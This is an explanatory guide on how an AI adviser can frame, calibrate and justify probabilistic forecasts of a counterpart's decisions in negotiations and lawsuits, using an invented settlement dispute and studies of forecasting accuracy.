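# How an AI adviser should present forecasts of the other side's decisions

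## What a forecast of the other side is, and why unaided judgment does poorly

People who negotiate, litigate or conduct diplomacy have to judge what the other side will do next, and some now ask an AI assistant. A forecast of the other side is a probability that a particular person or body will make a particular decision within a particular time, and it can later be checked against what happened. The *counterpart* is that person or body, such as an opposing litigant, a landlord or a foreign government. The *adviser* is the AI assistant that makes the forecast and presents it to the user.

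Users in many fields ask for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of a response if someone makes a stated move. A tenant renewing a lease asks whether the landlord will take 10% off the rent if she shows him a cheaper flat nearby. A company suing over an unpaid bill asks whether the defendant will pay a given sum to end the case. A foreign-ministry official asks whether a neighbouring government will pull its troops back from the border if a third country offers to mediate. Negotiation analysts have long used forecasts of this kind. According to the review *Negotiation Analysis*, they advise one side without presuming that the other is fully rational, and they judge a tactic largely by the spread of outcomes to expect if their client uses it.

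Users often confuse this forecast with what the counterpart wants or with what they themselves should do. The landlord probably wants a reliable tenant and no empty months, but he may still refuse the discount because his brother owns half the building or because he doubts that the cheaper flat exists. If an adviser tells the tenant only that the landlord would hate to lose her, she learns his motive but not how likely he is to agree. What she should do depends partly on the forecast and partly on her own circumstances, such as what moving would cost her. She cannot infer the chance of success from a recommendation to ask for 15%.

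### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast of 60% leaves a 40% chance that the event does not happen, so a single outcome can rarely show that the forecaster was wrong. The usual test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this means grouping past forecasts by the stated probability and counting how often the event happened in each group. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a worked example in which the event followed 9 of the 12 forecasts of 75%, an exact match. It also followed 2 of the 8 forecasts of 0%, a bad miss because the forecaster had ruled it out.

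The standard measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believed. For events that either happen or do not, the *Brier score* is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability stated for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The fence-sitter in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, who gives every event 50%, scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's own version adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and makes the worst possible result 2, so figures from different authors need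 a check before anyone compares them.

Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain each time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. Brier's ten printed forecasts, which did separate wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.10.

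### An invented settlement dispute

The numerical examples from here on use an invented dispute. The user is a supplier suing a former customer, the counterpart, for $500,000. The supplier has a 55% chance of winning the full sum and otherwise gets nothing. If the case goes to trial, each side will spend a further $80,000 that it cannot recover from the other.

These figures determine each party's *walk-away value*, which is what it expects to get or pay without a deal. The party being paid should accept no less than its walk-away value, and the party paying should offer no more than its own.

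- Supplier: 0.55 × $500,000 − $80,000 = $195,000
- Customer: 0.55 × $500,000 + $80,000 = $355,000

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) describes trial as the best alternative to a deal for a litigant who turns down a settlement and wants a judgment. The idea comes from Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, which compares every proposed agreement with the best alternative to it.

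Shapard (1984), in *The Influence of Rules Respecting Recovery of Attorneys' Fees on Settlement*, did the same calculation for a $100,000 claim in which the two sides disagreed about the odds. The plaintiff saw a 60% chance of winning and expected $12,000 in fees, so trial was worth $48,000 to him. The defendant saw a 50% chance of losing and expected $10,000 in fees, so he expected trial to cost him $60,000. Any settlement between those figures was better than trial for both. The method assumes, as Shapard states, that each party cares only about the money in this one lawsuit, that neither minds risk, and that the costs counted are future ones a settlement would save, not money already spent on lawyers.

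In the invented dispute, using the supplier's 55% estimate of its chance of winning, any payment between $195,000 and $355,000 leaves both sides better off than trial. The customer may still reject a $300,000 settlement. Shapard disputed the assumption that parties settle whenever a settlement is possible, and the customer will use its own estimate of the odds. If it puts the supplier's chance at 40%, it expects trial to cost $280,000 and should refuse to pay $300,000. If its estimate is more than 32 percentage points below the supplier's, the difference between the awards they expect exceeds their combined trial costs of $160,000, and no payment is acceptable to both.

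The adviser has considered three sums that the supplier might offer to accept. The table compares the adviser's forecasts with the user's. The last column shows the lowest chance of a supplier win at which paying would cost the customer no more than going to trial, if the customer cared only about money.

| Supplier offers to settle for | Adviser: chance of acceptance | User: chance of acceptance | Customer's break-even estimate |
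|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 60% | 80% | 32% |
| $300,000 | 35% | 80% | 44% |
| $380,000 | 10% | 80% | 60% |

The user is sure that any offer up to $380,000 has an 80% chance of being accepted, because the same company "folded in a week" in an earlier dispute. That is one past case, and the user has not yet said how much was at stake in it or how strong the claim was. The flat 80% is also odd because it implies that adding $140,000 to the price would make no difference to the customer, even though $380,000 is $25,000 more than the customer's expected cost of going to trial, using the supplier's own odds.

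Suppose the supplier asks for $300,000 and the customer refuses. The adviser's squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12, and the user's is 0.80², or 0.64. If the customer accepts, the adviser's error is about 0.42 and the user's is 0.04. The user would then feel vindicated, though the adviser had given acceptance a 35% chance.

### Eight real conflicts

The user's 80% is an example of unaided judgment, in which someone thinks about the situation and names the likely result without following a procedure. Kesten Green, then at Monash University, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested how well people do this. They gave experts and novices written descriptions of eight real conflicts (Green and Armstrong, 2007, in *The Ombudsman*). The experts specialized in conflict, forecasting or the relevant field, and each received conflicts that suited their speciality. The novices were undergraduates.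 Everyone chose from a list of three to six decisions that the parties might have made.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) took three of the descriptions from Armstrong's earlier research, which drew on press reports and a book of marketing cases. He based another on a television documentary about an investment decision at British Steel, and the principal negotiators on both sides of a nurses' pay strike helped him with the description of that dispute. The remaining three appeared in Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. For one of these, a quarrel over an employee's pay grade, he interviewed the three people at its centre. He changed names and other details, and dropped the answers of anyone who correctly identified the real case. In the 2002 experiments he told the unaided judges that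 the conflict had already happened and asked them to predict the actual decision without conferring or looking anything up.

Green and Armstrong collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices. The experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a release from INFORMS, the study's publisher. Picking at random from the listed options would have been right 28% of the time. With 106 expert forecasts, luck could easily produce a four-point lead over guessing.

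More experienced experts were not more accurate. Experts with less than five years in their field were right in 36% of 57 forecasts, and those with more were right in 29% of 48. Confident forecasts were not more accurate either. Green and Armstrong measured confidence by asking experts how likely they would have been to change their answer given more time. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and the 35 low-confidence ones 41%. These groups are too small to show that confidence makes a forecaster worse, but the results give a user no reason to treat a feeling of certainty as evidence. Green and Armstrong also asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how often each decision would occur, hoping that thinking about frequencies would improve accuracy. The resulting 89 forecasts were no more accurate than 96 from novices who just picked the most likely decision.

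The results vary widely around the averages. In his 2005 paper, Green pooled 354 novice forecasts of the same eight conflicts, including some from an earlier version of the study with Armstrong, and broke the results down by case.

| Conflict | Decision to forecast | Right by chance | Right by unaided novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | How the Dutch government would answer artists demanding public money | 17% | 5% |
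| 55% Pay Plan | Whether American football players would strike, and for how long | 25% | 13% |
| Distribution Channel | Whether supermarkets would take up an appliance maker's sales plan | 33% | 15% |
| Telco Takeover | Whether two US telephone companies would do a deal, and on whose terms | 25% | 29% |
| Zenith Investment | Whether a steelmaker would build two new plants, one or none | 33% | 35% |
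| Personal Grievance | How mediation over an employee's pay grade would end | 25% | 35% |
| Water Dispute | Whether Iraq would attack Syria in 1975 or Syria would release more river water | 33% | 51% |
| Nurses Dispute | How nurses and management would settle a pay strike | 33% | 64% |

In the top three rows, the novices did much worse than chance. They made sixty forecasts of the artists' dispute and got about three right, where random guessing would have got ten. Something in the description evidently led most of them to the same wrong decision. A forecaster in that position feels no doubt, and asking more people of the same kind would only have added votes for the mistake. In the nurses' strike, the natural reading was usually correct. Forecasters can't tell from their own impressions which kind of case they are facing.

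Green and Armstrong attribute the failure to complexity. Parties to a conflict act and react many times, changing as they do, and few people can follow such a sequence in their heads. The customer in the invented dispute might answer an offer of $300,000 with a counter-offer, wait for a ruling from the judge, or hand the matter to a new finance director. The 2002 paper adds explanations from earlier research. People in a conflict pay too little attention to how the other side's choices will depend on their own, and experienced forecasters often ignore *base rates*, which are how often each outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Lawyers have overestimated their chances of reaching even the minimum goal they set for a case, according to survey work that *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (2019) describes. Structured analogies and simulated interaction, both more systematic methods,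 did better on conflicts from the same set.

The evidence is limited. It covers only eight conflicts. Green chose ones on which information was readily available, and acknowledged that he could not show them to be representative. The forecasters were people, so the results bear more directly on the user's 80% than on an AI model's skill. The forecasters also worked from a short text with the identities removed. Syria became "Midistan", so a specialist on the Syrian government of 1975 could not use what he knew of it. A lawyer who has dealt with the customer for two years has more information, but also represents one side. Because the researchers marked a single choice right or wrong, the percentages measure how often people picked the correct decision. They do not show whether someone who felt 60% sure was right 60% of the time.

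The fixed lists did not always include an option that fully matched what the parties decided, even though the researchers wrote the options for six of the eight conflicts after the outcome was known. Green asked five raters to compare each option with the actual decision, and in three conflicts most raters found no complete match. One was the nurses' strike, where novices had scored best. Green had counted a compromise as the correct option there, but one rater objected that it left out where between their positions the two sides had settled.

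## Turning "what will they do?" into a question with a checkable answer

The supplier in the invented dispute might start by asking the adviser, "Will they fold?" Nobody could score the answer, because the customer could pay $300,000 next week or $150,000 next year, and either could count as folding. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, could be said to expand when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

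To make the question checkable, the adviser first identifies the decision and who will make it. The customer's lawyer will send the reply, but someone else will probably decide its content. The adviser then lists the possible outcomes, sets a deadline and names the record that will settle the answer. The recorded answer is the question's *resolution*. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also call for exact units and a time zone.

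The supplier's question becomes, "If our lawyer emails an offer to settle for $300,000 on 8 January 2027, how will the customer have responded by 5 p.m. Chicago time on 29 January?" The supplier will check the answer in its lawyer's email account.

| Outcome at the deadline | What counts | Adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Written agreement to pay $300,000 on the terms offered | 35% |
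| Counter | Written proposal of another sum or other terms | 40% |
| Refuse | Written rejection with no alternative | 15% |
| No reply | Silence, or a message that does none of the above | 10% |

The outcomes have to cover every case without overlapping. A promise to pay the $300,000 in instalments could be read as an acceptance, so the adviser decides in advance to count it as a counter-offer. If the customer refuses in the first week and accepts in the third, the last reply before the deadline counts. If the email never arrived, the question is void because the customer had nothing to answer. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction in its design for a negotiation experiment, where walking away counts as not accepting but a lost reply is treated as missing data.

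Listing every outcome also lets the adviser check that the probabilities add up to 100%. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) report six studies using tort, custody and antitrust cases, and found that lawyers' probabilities often add up to more than 100%. The lawyers gave an outcome a higher probability when the description broke it into more detailed possibilities. An adviser could make the same mistake if it considered a lower sum, instalments and a confidentiality clause one at a time, and so give counter-offers a total probability far above 40%.

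The record needed to answer the question has to exist when the deadline comes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn rough ideas into 14,073 precise questions, then kept about one in nine after checks for ambiguity, quality and duplicates. A human forecaster checked 100 of the remaining questions and voided three, two of them because the source named in the question did not publish the needed data. The researchers estimate their overall rate of voided questions at about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

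Concluding that something did not happen takes particular care. One of their questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the AI agents resolved it wrongly. Finding no news of an obscure event does not show that it didn't happen. Similarly, someone should check the lawyer's spam folder before recording that the other side did not reply.

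### Bluffs and withdrawals

"Are they bluffing?" mixes a present fact with a future decision. Suppose a landlord tells his tenant that another applicant will pay the full rent. She could ask whether that applicant exists, but she mainly needs to know what the landlord will do if she holds out. The adviser can rewrite her question as "If I write by 11 January that I will renew only at 10% less, will the landlord sign a lease at that rent or below by 31 January?" She can check the answer by whether he has signed such a lease by that date.

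The answer won't prove whether the landlord was bluffing. He might turn away a real applicant to keep a tenant he knows, or refuse a lower rent out of stubbornness when no applicant exists. If the tenant gives in and pays the full rent, the question is void and she never learns what he would have done.

The foreign-ministry official might ask, "Are they serious about pulling back?" A checkable version is "If a third country publicly offers to mediate by 15 January, will the neighbouring government have removed all army units from within 20 kilometres of the border by 31 March, according to the ceasefire monitors' weekly report?" If the monitors stop publishing, the question could fall back on a named institute's analysis of satellite images. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends fall-back criteria for such cases.

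Whether the government will announce a withdrawal is a separate question from whether it will withdraw. Bosse and colleagues noticed that for questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no.

A precisely worded question can also differ from what the user meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who foresaw events correctly but lost on a technicality in the rules. If the official cares about artillery that can fire 30 kilometres, a 20-kilometre line is the wrong test. The adviser should show the user the rewritten question before making a forecast.

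### Forecasts that depend on the user's move

All three rewritten questions begin with "if" because the user still has a choice to make. Suppose the adviser forecasts only whether the lawsuit will settle by 29 January. It thinks the supplier has a 50% chance of asking for $240,000 and a 25% chance each of asking for $300,000 or $380,000. Using the acceptance rates from the first section, the chance of a settlement is

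0.50 × 60% + 0.25 × 35% + 0.25 × 10% ≈ 41%

That number doesn't apply to any of the three offers. It also depends on a guess about what the supplier will choose to do.

Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast changes the outcome it describes. Suppose the supplier will ask for $380,000 if the adviser puts the chance of settlement at 50% or more, and for $240,000 otherwise. The customer has a 10% chance of accepting the high price and a 60% chance of accepting the low one. A forecast of 60% therefore leads to a 10% chance of settlement, and a forecast of 10% leads to a 60% chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses such cases and proposes a separate forecast for each action. The supplier can then read the forecast for each price and choose any of them without making the forecasts wrong,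 provided the customer doesn't see them, although only the forecast for the chosen price can be checked against what happens.

### Moves seen in records and moves the user chooses

An adviser might estimate these conditional forecasts from past negotiations by looking at what happened after someone conceded. That gives P(response | history, move seen in records), the chance of a response when people chose the move for their own reasons. The supplier needs P(response | history, do(move)), the chance of a response if it makes the move whether or not people in its position usually would. Jiang and Wang explain that the two can differ because people often concede when they already expect agreement, so agreement follows even when the concession made no difference. They also found that researchers have rarely tested the second kind of forecast on real people.

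Suppose the adviser has records of 200 past negotiations, half of them going well before anyone decided whether to concede.

| State of the talks | Accepted after a concession | Accepted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Going well | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Going badly | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Concessions made no difference within each kind of talks, although the bottom row makes them look twice as effective as holding firm. To estimate the effect of conceding, the adviser weights the acceptance rate for each kind of talks by how common that kind was: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The same calculation for holding firm gives 45%.

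The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) does this calculation for twenty invented heart patients. Of the 13 who received transplants, 7 died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not. The transplant group contained more patients in critical condition, and after weighting for that, the risk of death was 50% with or without a transplant.

Betting markets have the same problem. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight discusses a 2022 market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. The gap could mean that the declaration would provoke a launch, or that it would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other dangerous steps. dynomight thought the first explanation more likely, but the prices don't show which is correct.

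Past records can still answer the supplier's question under three conditions, which *Causal Inference* sets out for medicine and Jiang and Wang apply to conversations:

- The move is well defined. "Made a concession" covers both a 2% discount and a 30% one, and an average over the two describes neither.
- The records include whatever influenced both the choice of move and the response. If past negotiators conceded after friendly phone calls that nobody wrote down, the adviser can't adjust for those calls.
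- Negotiators sometimes made each move in each kind of situation. If nobody ever held firm after losing an early ruling, the records contain no evidence about doing so.

The adviser cannot confirm the second condition from the records, and the textbook describes the conditions as "often heroic". The adviser should name the most likely missing influence and say whether it would raise or lower the estimate. For example, if negotiators concede mainly when talks are collapsing, their records will make concessions look worse than they are.

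Choosing moves at random avoids the problem, because the state of the talks then doesn't influence who concedes. An insurer with thousands of small claims could randomly vary its opening offers, but the supplier can't do this because it has only one lawsuit.

Language models can confuse the two questions even without a table of records. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper deciding whether to buy each of 40 products at various prices. When they raised a product's price, the model also assumed that rival products cost more and that the shopper had paid more last time. Its simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices, while 991 real survey respondents bought less as prices rose.

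When the researchers then told the models that the price had been drawn at random, prediction errors fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, so the size of the gain may differ for current ones. But the ambiguity is in the prompt, so even a more capable model can't give one answer that is right for both readings.

An adviser asked about a $240,000 offer might similarly assume that the supplier's evidence is weak, since suppliers with weak evidence often ask for less. The user should tell the adviser that the evidence is the same at every price. The forecast should still include the possibility that the customer may see the low price as a sign of weakness, because the offer itself would cause that reaction.

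More recent models still have trouble with conditional forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models a report on a computer strategy game, asked for forecasts, then revealed one later fact and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Every model did worse than a baseline that ignored the fact and relied only on how often the event happened in other games. The models did better with a vaccination programme in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the programme. Neither simulation included a human counterpart.

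### Splitting a decision into steps

Several people may have to agree before the customer can accept. Suppose the finance director has to recommend the $300,000 payment, the board has to approve it and an insurer has to consent. The adviser can estimate each step and multiply:

P(accept) = P(director recommends) × P(board approves, given the recommendation) × P(insurer consents, given both)

= 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 35%

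The formula holds only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps went the right way. An adviser that considers the three people separately can badly underestimate the chance that they all agree, because all three will read the same assessment from the customer's trial lawyer. A gloomy assessment makes each of them more willing to pay, and a confident one makes each less willing. Considered separately, each might have a 55% chance of agreeing, and 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 is about 17%, half the correct figure.

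Multiplying the separate chances that the board and the insurer will agree can also give too high a figure. If the board will pay only when the insurer bears most of the cost, and the insurer will consent only when the company bears most of it, they will seldom both agree. An article on decision trees in Dispute Resolution Magazine (2015) therefore advises litigators to assess each uncertain step in relation to the others.

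A chain of steps can also leave out another way of reaching the same outcome. If the chief executive could accept the offer without the board, the adviser has to add the chance of that happening. Small errors in the steps also compound. Taking ten percentage points off each of the three steps reduces the result from 35% to 22%. The adviser should therefore estimate the probability of the whole decision directly as well and, if the two figures disagree, look for the reason.

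Smaller questions can help even when nobody multiplies their probabilities together. On 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had one AI agent write three to five subquestions and another model research and forecast them. A final model read those results and forecast the main question. Adding the subquestion results improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, though some of the gain may have come from newer information, because the subquestion research happened two days after the original research.

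### When no record will settle the question

Metaculus recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could give a question a definite answer. "Is the customer negotiating in good faith?" fails because two people who knew every fact could still disagree. "What is the most the finance director would have paid?" may pass, but the director will probably never reveal the figure, so nobody could score the forecast.

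In either case the adviser should tell the user that it can't offer a checkable forecast, and ask what decision depends on the answer. If the supplier is asking about good faith because it is deciding whether to pay for a mediator, several smaller questions would help, such as whether the customer will hand over the invoices it promised by 22 January and whether someone with authority to settle will attend the mediation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions for policy problems whose answers may not be known for decades.

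The adviser can give a probability for each smaller question. It can describe its view of the customer's good faith in words and say that this view can't be checked against any outcome. It should not put a percentage on good faith, because that would look like a forecast someone could later score.

The adviser should also explain how the substitutes might mislead. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that a substitute may be only loosely tied to what the user cares about, and that people may act just to satisfy the criterion. If the customer learns that the supplier takes attendance as a sign of good faith, it can send a director without intending to pay.

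## Starting from base rates

The adviser estimates a 35% chance that the customer will accept the $300,000 offer. It reaches this estimate by starting with the base rate for similar offers and adjusting for information about this customer. Forecasters call the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate the *reference class*.

Suppose the supplier's law firm has a record of 40 pretrial settlement offers from earlier lawsuits over unpaid bills. In each lawsuit, a supplier suing another company offered to settle for between 50% and 70% of its claim. The current $300,000 offer is 60% of the $500,000 claim, so it falls in that range. The defendants in those lawsuits accepted 10 of the 40 offers within three weeks, a base rate of 25%.

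Forty offers can't fix the rate precisely. Statisticians often express the doubt as a 95% interval. A formula by Edwin Wilson suits small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of offers and z is 1.96. With p = 0.25 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 14% to 40%, far below the user's 80%. If the 40 offers were a random sample of all such offers, intervals calculated this way would contain the true acceptance rate about 95% of the time.

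### Choosing the reference class

The past cases should involve the same decision as the one being forecast. The supplier wants to know whether a company will accept a stated sum within three weeks. The share of lawsuits that eventually settle is a different figure, since a case can settle on the fifth offer after four refusals. The record also has to include cases that didn't settle. If the firm had kept correspondence only from cases that settled, its offers would look more successful than they were.

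The adviser then has to decide how closely the past cases should resemble this one. The table shows three classes it might use.

| Reference class | Offers | Accepted | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any settlement offer in a commercial lawsuit | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 38% to 42% |
| Unpaid-bill suits between companies, offer at 50–70% of the claim | 40 | 10 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| The same, where the customer had a new finance director | 4 | 2 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

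The top row has the narrowest interval, but it includes low offers from plaintiffs with weak cases who asked for a tenth of their claim, and defendants often accept those. The interval reflects only sampling error, so another 2,000 offers of the same mixture would narrow it further, but the rate still wouldn't apply to this offer.

The cases in the bottom row are more like the dispute, but a single different reply would have changed their rate to 25% or 75%. The user remembers this customer giving in within a week, but that is only one case, so the interval for the rate runs from 21% to 100%.

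The adviser can use the four closest offers without taking their 50% at face value. Of the other 36 offers in the middle row, companies accepted 8, or 22%. The adviser might give that rate the weight of 20 offers and add the four:

(0.22 × 20 + 2) / (20 + 4) ≈ 27%

The weight of 20 is a judgment about how much a new finance director is likely to matter. If the adviser thought the new director mattered a great deal, it would give the other 36 offers less weight. In this example the estimate stays close to 25% over a wide range of weights, so the adviser can keep the simpler figure.

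The adviser should choose the features that define the reference class before it looks at the outcomes. Otherwise, with 40 offers and enough features to try, someone hoping for a high rate can usually find a few cases that produce one. Price as a share of the claim is a sensible feature because it plausibly affects the reply, while the day of the week the offer went out probably isn't. If two defensible classes give different rates, the adviser should show the user both.

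Past cases also go out of date. In *The Predictable Court* (2026), Stiglitz forecast US Supreme Court decisions from about a thousand cases going back only to 2010, because older ones might dilute the information about how today's justices vote. But too short a period can also be a problem. Stiglitz re-ran a statistical method from *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) on the 2024–25 term. The method got 70% of cases right using only the two previous terms in which the same nine justices had sat, and 72% using cases back to 2010. The difference is about one case, and Stiglitz had to simplify the method for the longer period, so this is weak evidence about how far back to go.

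### Adjusting for evidence about this case

In December the customer's lawyer asked for an invoice-by-invoice breakdown of the debt. A company preparing to pay might want one to justify the payment to its board, but a company preparing for trial would want one too. In the firm's records, the other side had made the same request before 8 of the 10 accepted offers (80%) and before 15 of the 30 others (50%). The request is therefore 1.6 times as likely from a company about to accept as from one that isn't, and this figure is called the *likelihood ratio*.

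Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

- A base rate of 25% means odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.333.
- Multiplying by 1.6 gives 0.533.
- Converting back to a probability gives 0.533 / 1.533, or about 35%.

Counting the offers directly also gives 35%. The other side had asked for a breakdown before 23 of the 40 offers, and it accepted 8 of those 23. When the records are complete, updating on evidence and narrowing the reference class are the same calculation. Either way, the estimate rests on 23 offers instead of 40, so the adviser's interval widens to between 19% and 55%.

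The odds form is most useful when nobody has counted how often the evidence precedes each decision. The adviser then has to estimate the ratio by asking how often a company about to accept would act this way, and how often a company about to refuse would. People easily forget the second question. A friendly phone call from the customer's lawyer fits with acceptance, but lawyers are also friendly before their clients refuse. If the call is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change.

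Suppose the lawyer also asks for signed delivery notes, and this request too is 1.6 times as common before an acceptance. Multiplying by 1.6 again, which would raise the forecast to 46%, is right only if the ratio still holds among companies that have already asked for a breakdown. If both requests come from the same accountant's checklist, the second adds no information and the forecast stays at 35%.

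The adviser also shouldn't adjust the base rate for a fact that defines the class. All 40 offers went to companies with unpaid bills, so the customer's unpaid bill is no reason to go above 25%.

### Forecasting 102,721 lawsuits

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this approach in civil courts. It covers 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the other 34% ended in a recorded settlement.

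The researchers used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about each document and write a short summary. They then converted the texts into numbers to measure their similarity, and found the 10, 50 and 1,000 resolved cases most like each new filing. They calculated the plaintiffs' win rate in each group and put these rates into a forecasting model, along with facts such as the area of law, the types of party and the past results of the judge and law firms. The model learned from the data how much weight to give each input, so the researchers did not have to choose a single reference class.

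The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The model made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on the record by then. It predicted the right outcome for 61% of about 140,000 documents. Settlement was the most common outcome among the test documents, and always predicting it would have been right for 45%.

A small group of cases was very predictable, which the average doesn't show. When the model put the probability of a plaintiff win above 90%, it was right 97% of the time. Its equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. About one document in twenty received a forecast this confident in either direction. In the middle of the probability range, the model was right about half the time.

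The five most informative features were all plaintiff win rates in similar earlier cases. Facts about judges and law firms added little. Lera and colleagues suggest that the influence of judges and lawyers may already show up in the documents and in the results of similar cases.

They also tested how much the extra detail helped, by comparing the full model with one that knew only basic facts such as the area of law and the stage of the case. The basic model was right 58% of the time, three points less than the full one. They then sorted the documents by how uncertain the full model was, using a measure called entropy:

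H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the three outcomes. H is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 1, and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome a probability of 1/3.

| | Most predictable fifteenth of documents | Least predictable fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two models disagreed | 3% | 45% |
| Which was right when they disagreed | Full model 90%, basic model 2% | About equal, basic model slightly ahead |

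The extra detail thus helped most where the outcome was already fairly clear, and didn't help in the hardest cases. Waiting for more documents didn't help either, since among cases of the same final length, forecasts were on average no more certain late in the case than at the start. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the hard cases depend on unsettled law or on facts that never reach the public file.

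Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than those involving individuals or governments. The invented dispute is between two companies, so the adviser should expect the court file to add less to the forecast than the user hopes. It should also look for local records, because the model's accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained it in some states and tested it in others.

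The study also shows how much a base rate depends on what is counted. Its settlement rate of 34% is about half the two-thirds rate that earlier researchers estimated for two federal districts. Many private settlements appear in the court file only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as plaintiff losses. Settlements made up 34% of all cases but 45% of the test documents, partly because a case with ten documents counts ten times in the second figure.

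The supplier's 55% is its chance of winning if the case goes to trial, while the 22% plaintiff win rate is a share of all cases, including those that settled or that a judge dismissed early. A supplier who overlooked this difference might think its own 55% wildly optimistic. None of these figures gives the chance that a defendant will accept a particular offer. The adviser still needs something like the firm's 40 offers to estimate that.

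### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, largely because the justices tend to choose cases they think a lower court got wrong. Any forecaster therefore has to be more accurate than always predicting "reverse". Stiglitz trained a language model on court filings, lower-court rulings and transcripts of oral argument, where justices question the lawyers. He used cases through the 2023–24 term for training and the 56 cases from the next term for testing.

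| Forecaster | Justices' votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human forecasting site | 81% | 76% |

People on the forecasting site could read news commentary and wait until just before each decision to answer, while the model had to answer when oral argument ended. The model got 46 cases right (82%), five more than if it had predicted "reverse" every time. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes the 73% from always predicting "reverse".

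The model did poorly when the Court upheld the lower court. It identified 7 of the 15 such cases, including only one of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz considers it sensible that the model falls back on the most common outcome when it finds little evidence in a case. An adviser should do the same, provided that it gives the base rate as a probability. Stiglitz compares the model's Brier score of 0.17 for votes with the 0.35 of a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. A forecaster who gave each vote a 65% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23, which is a fairer standard and harder to beat.

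An adviser can also put a case in the wrong class because of its most striking feature. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all since superseded) to forecast every case argued in the 2025–26 term. The models predicted too often that the justices would split along ideological lines, particularly in politically prominent cases, many of which the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

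Stillwell and Harrington also found that the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the justices' ideological alignment and owed little to analysis of the case.

Ideology is still useful information. In Stiglitz's test, the model got eight of the nine 6–3 cases right, and many such cases follow the usual ideological lines. It got only six of the ten 7–2 cases right. The mistake is assuming that a politically charged case must be an ideological one. An adviser could make the same mistake with the customer if it read an angry letter and treated the dispute as a feud, when the finance director was only comparing $300,000 with the cost of a trial.

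### "This case is different"

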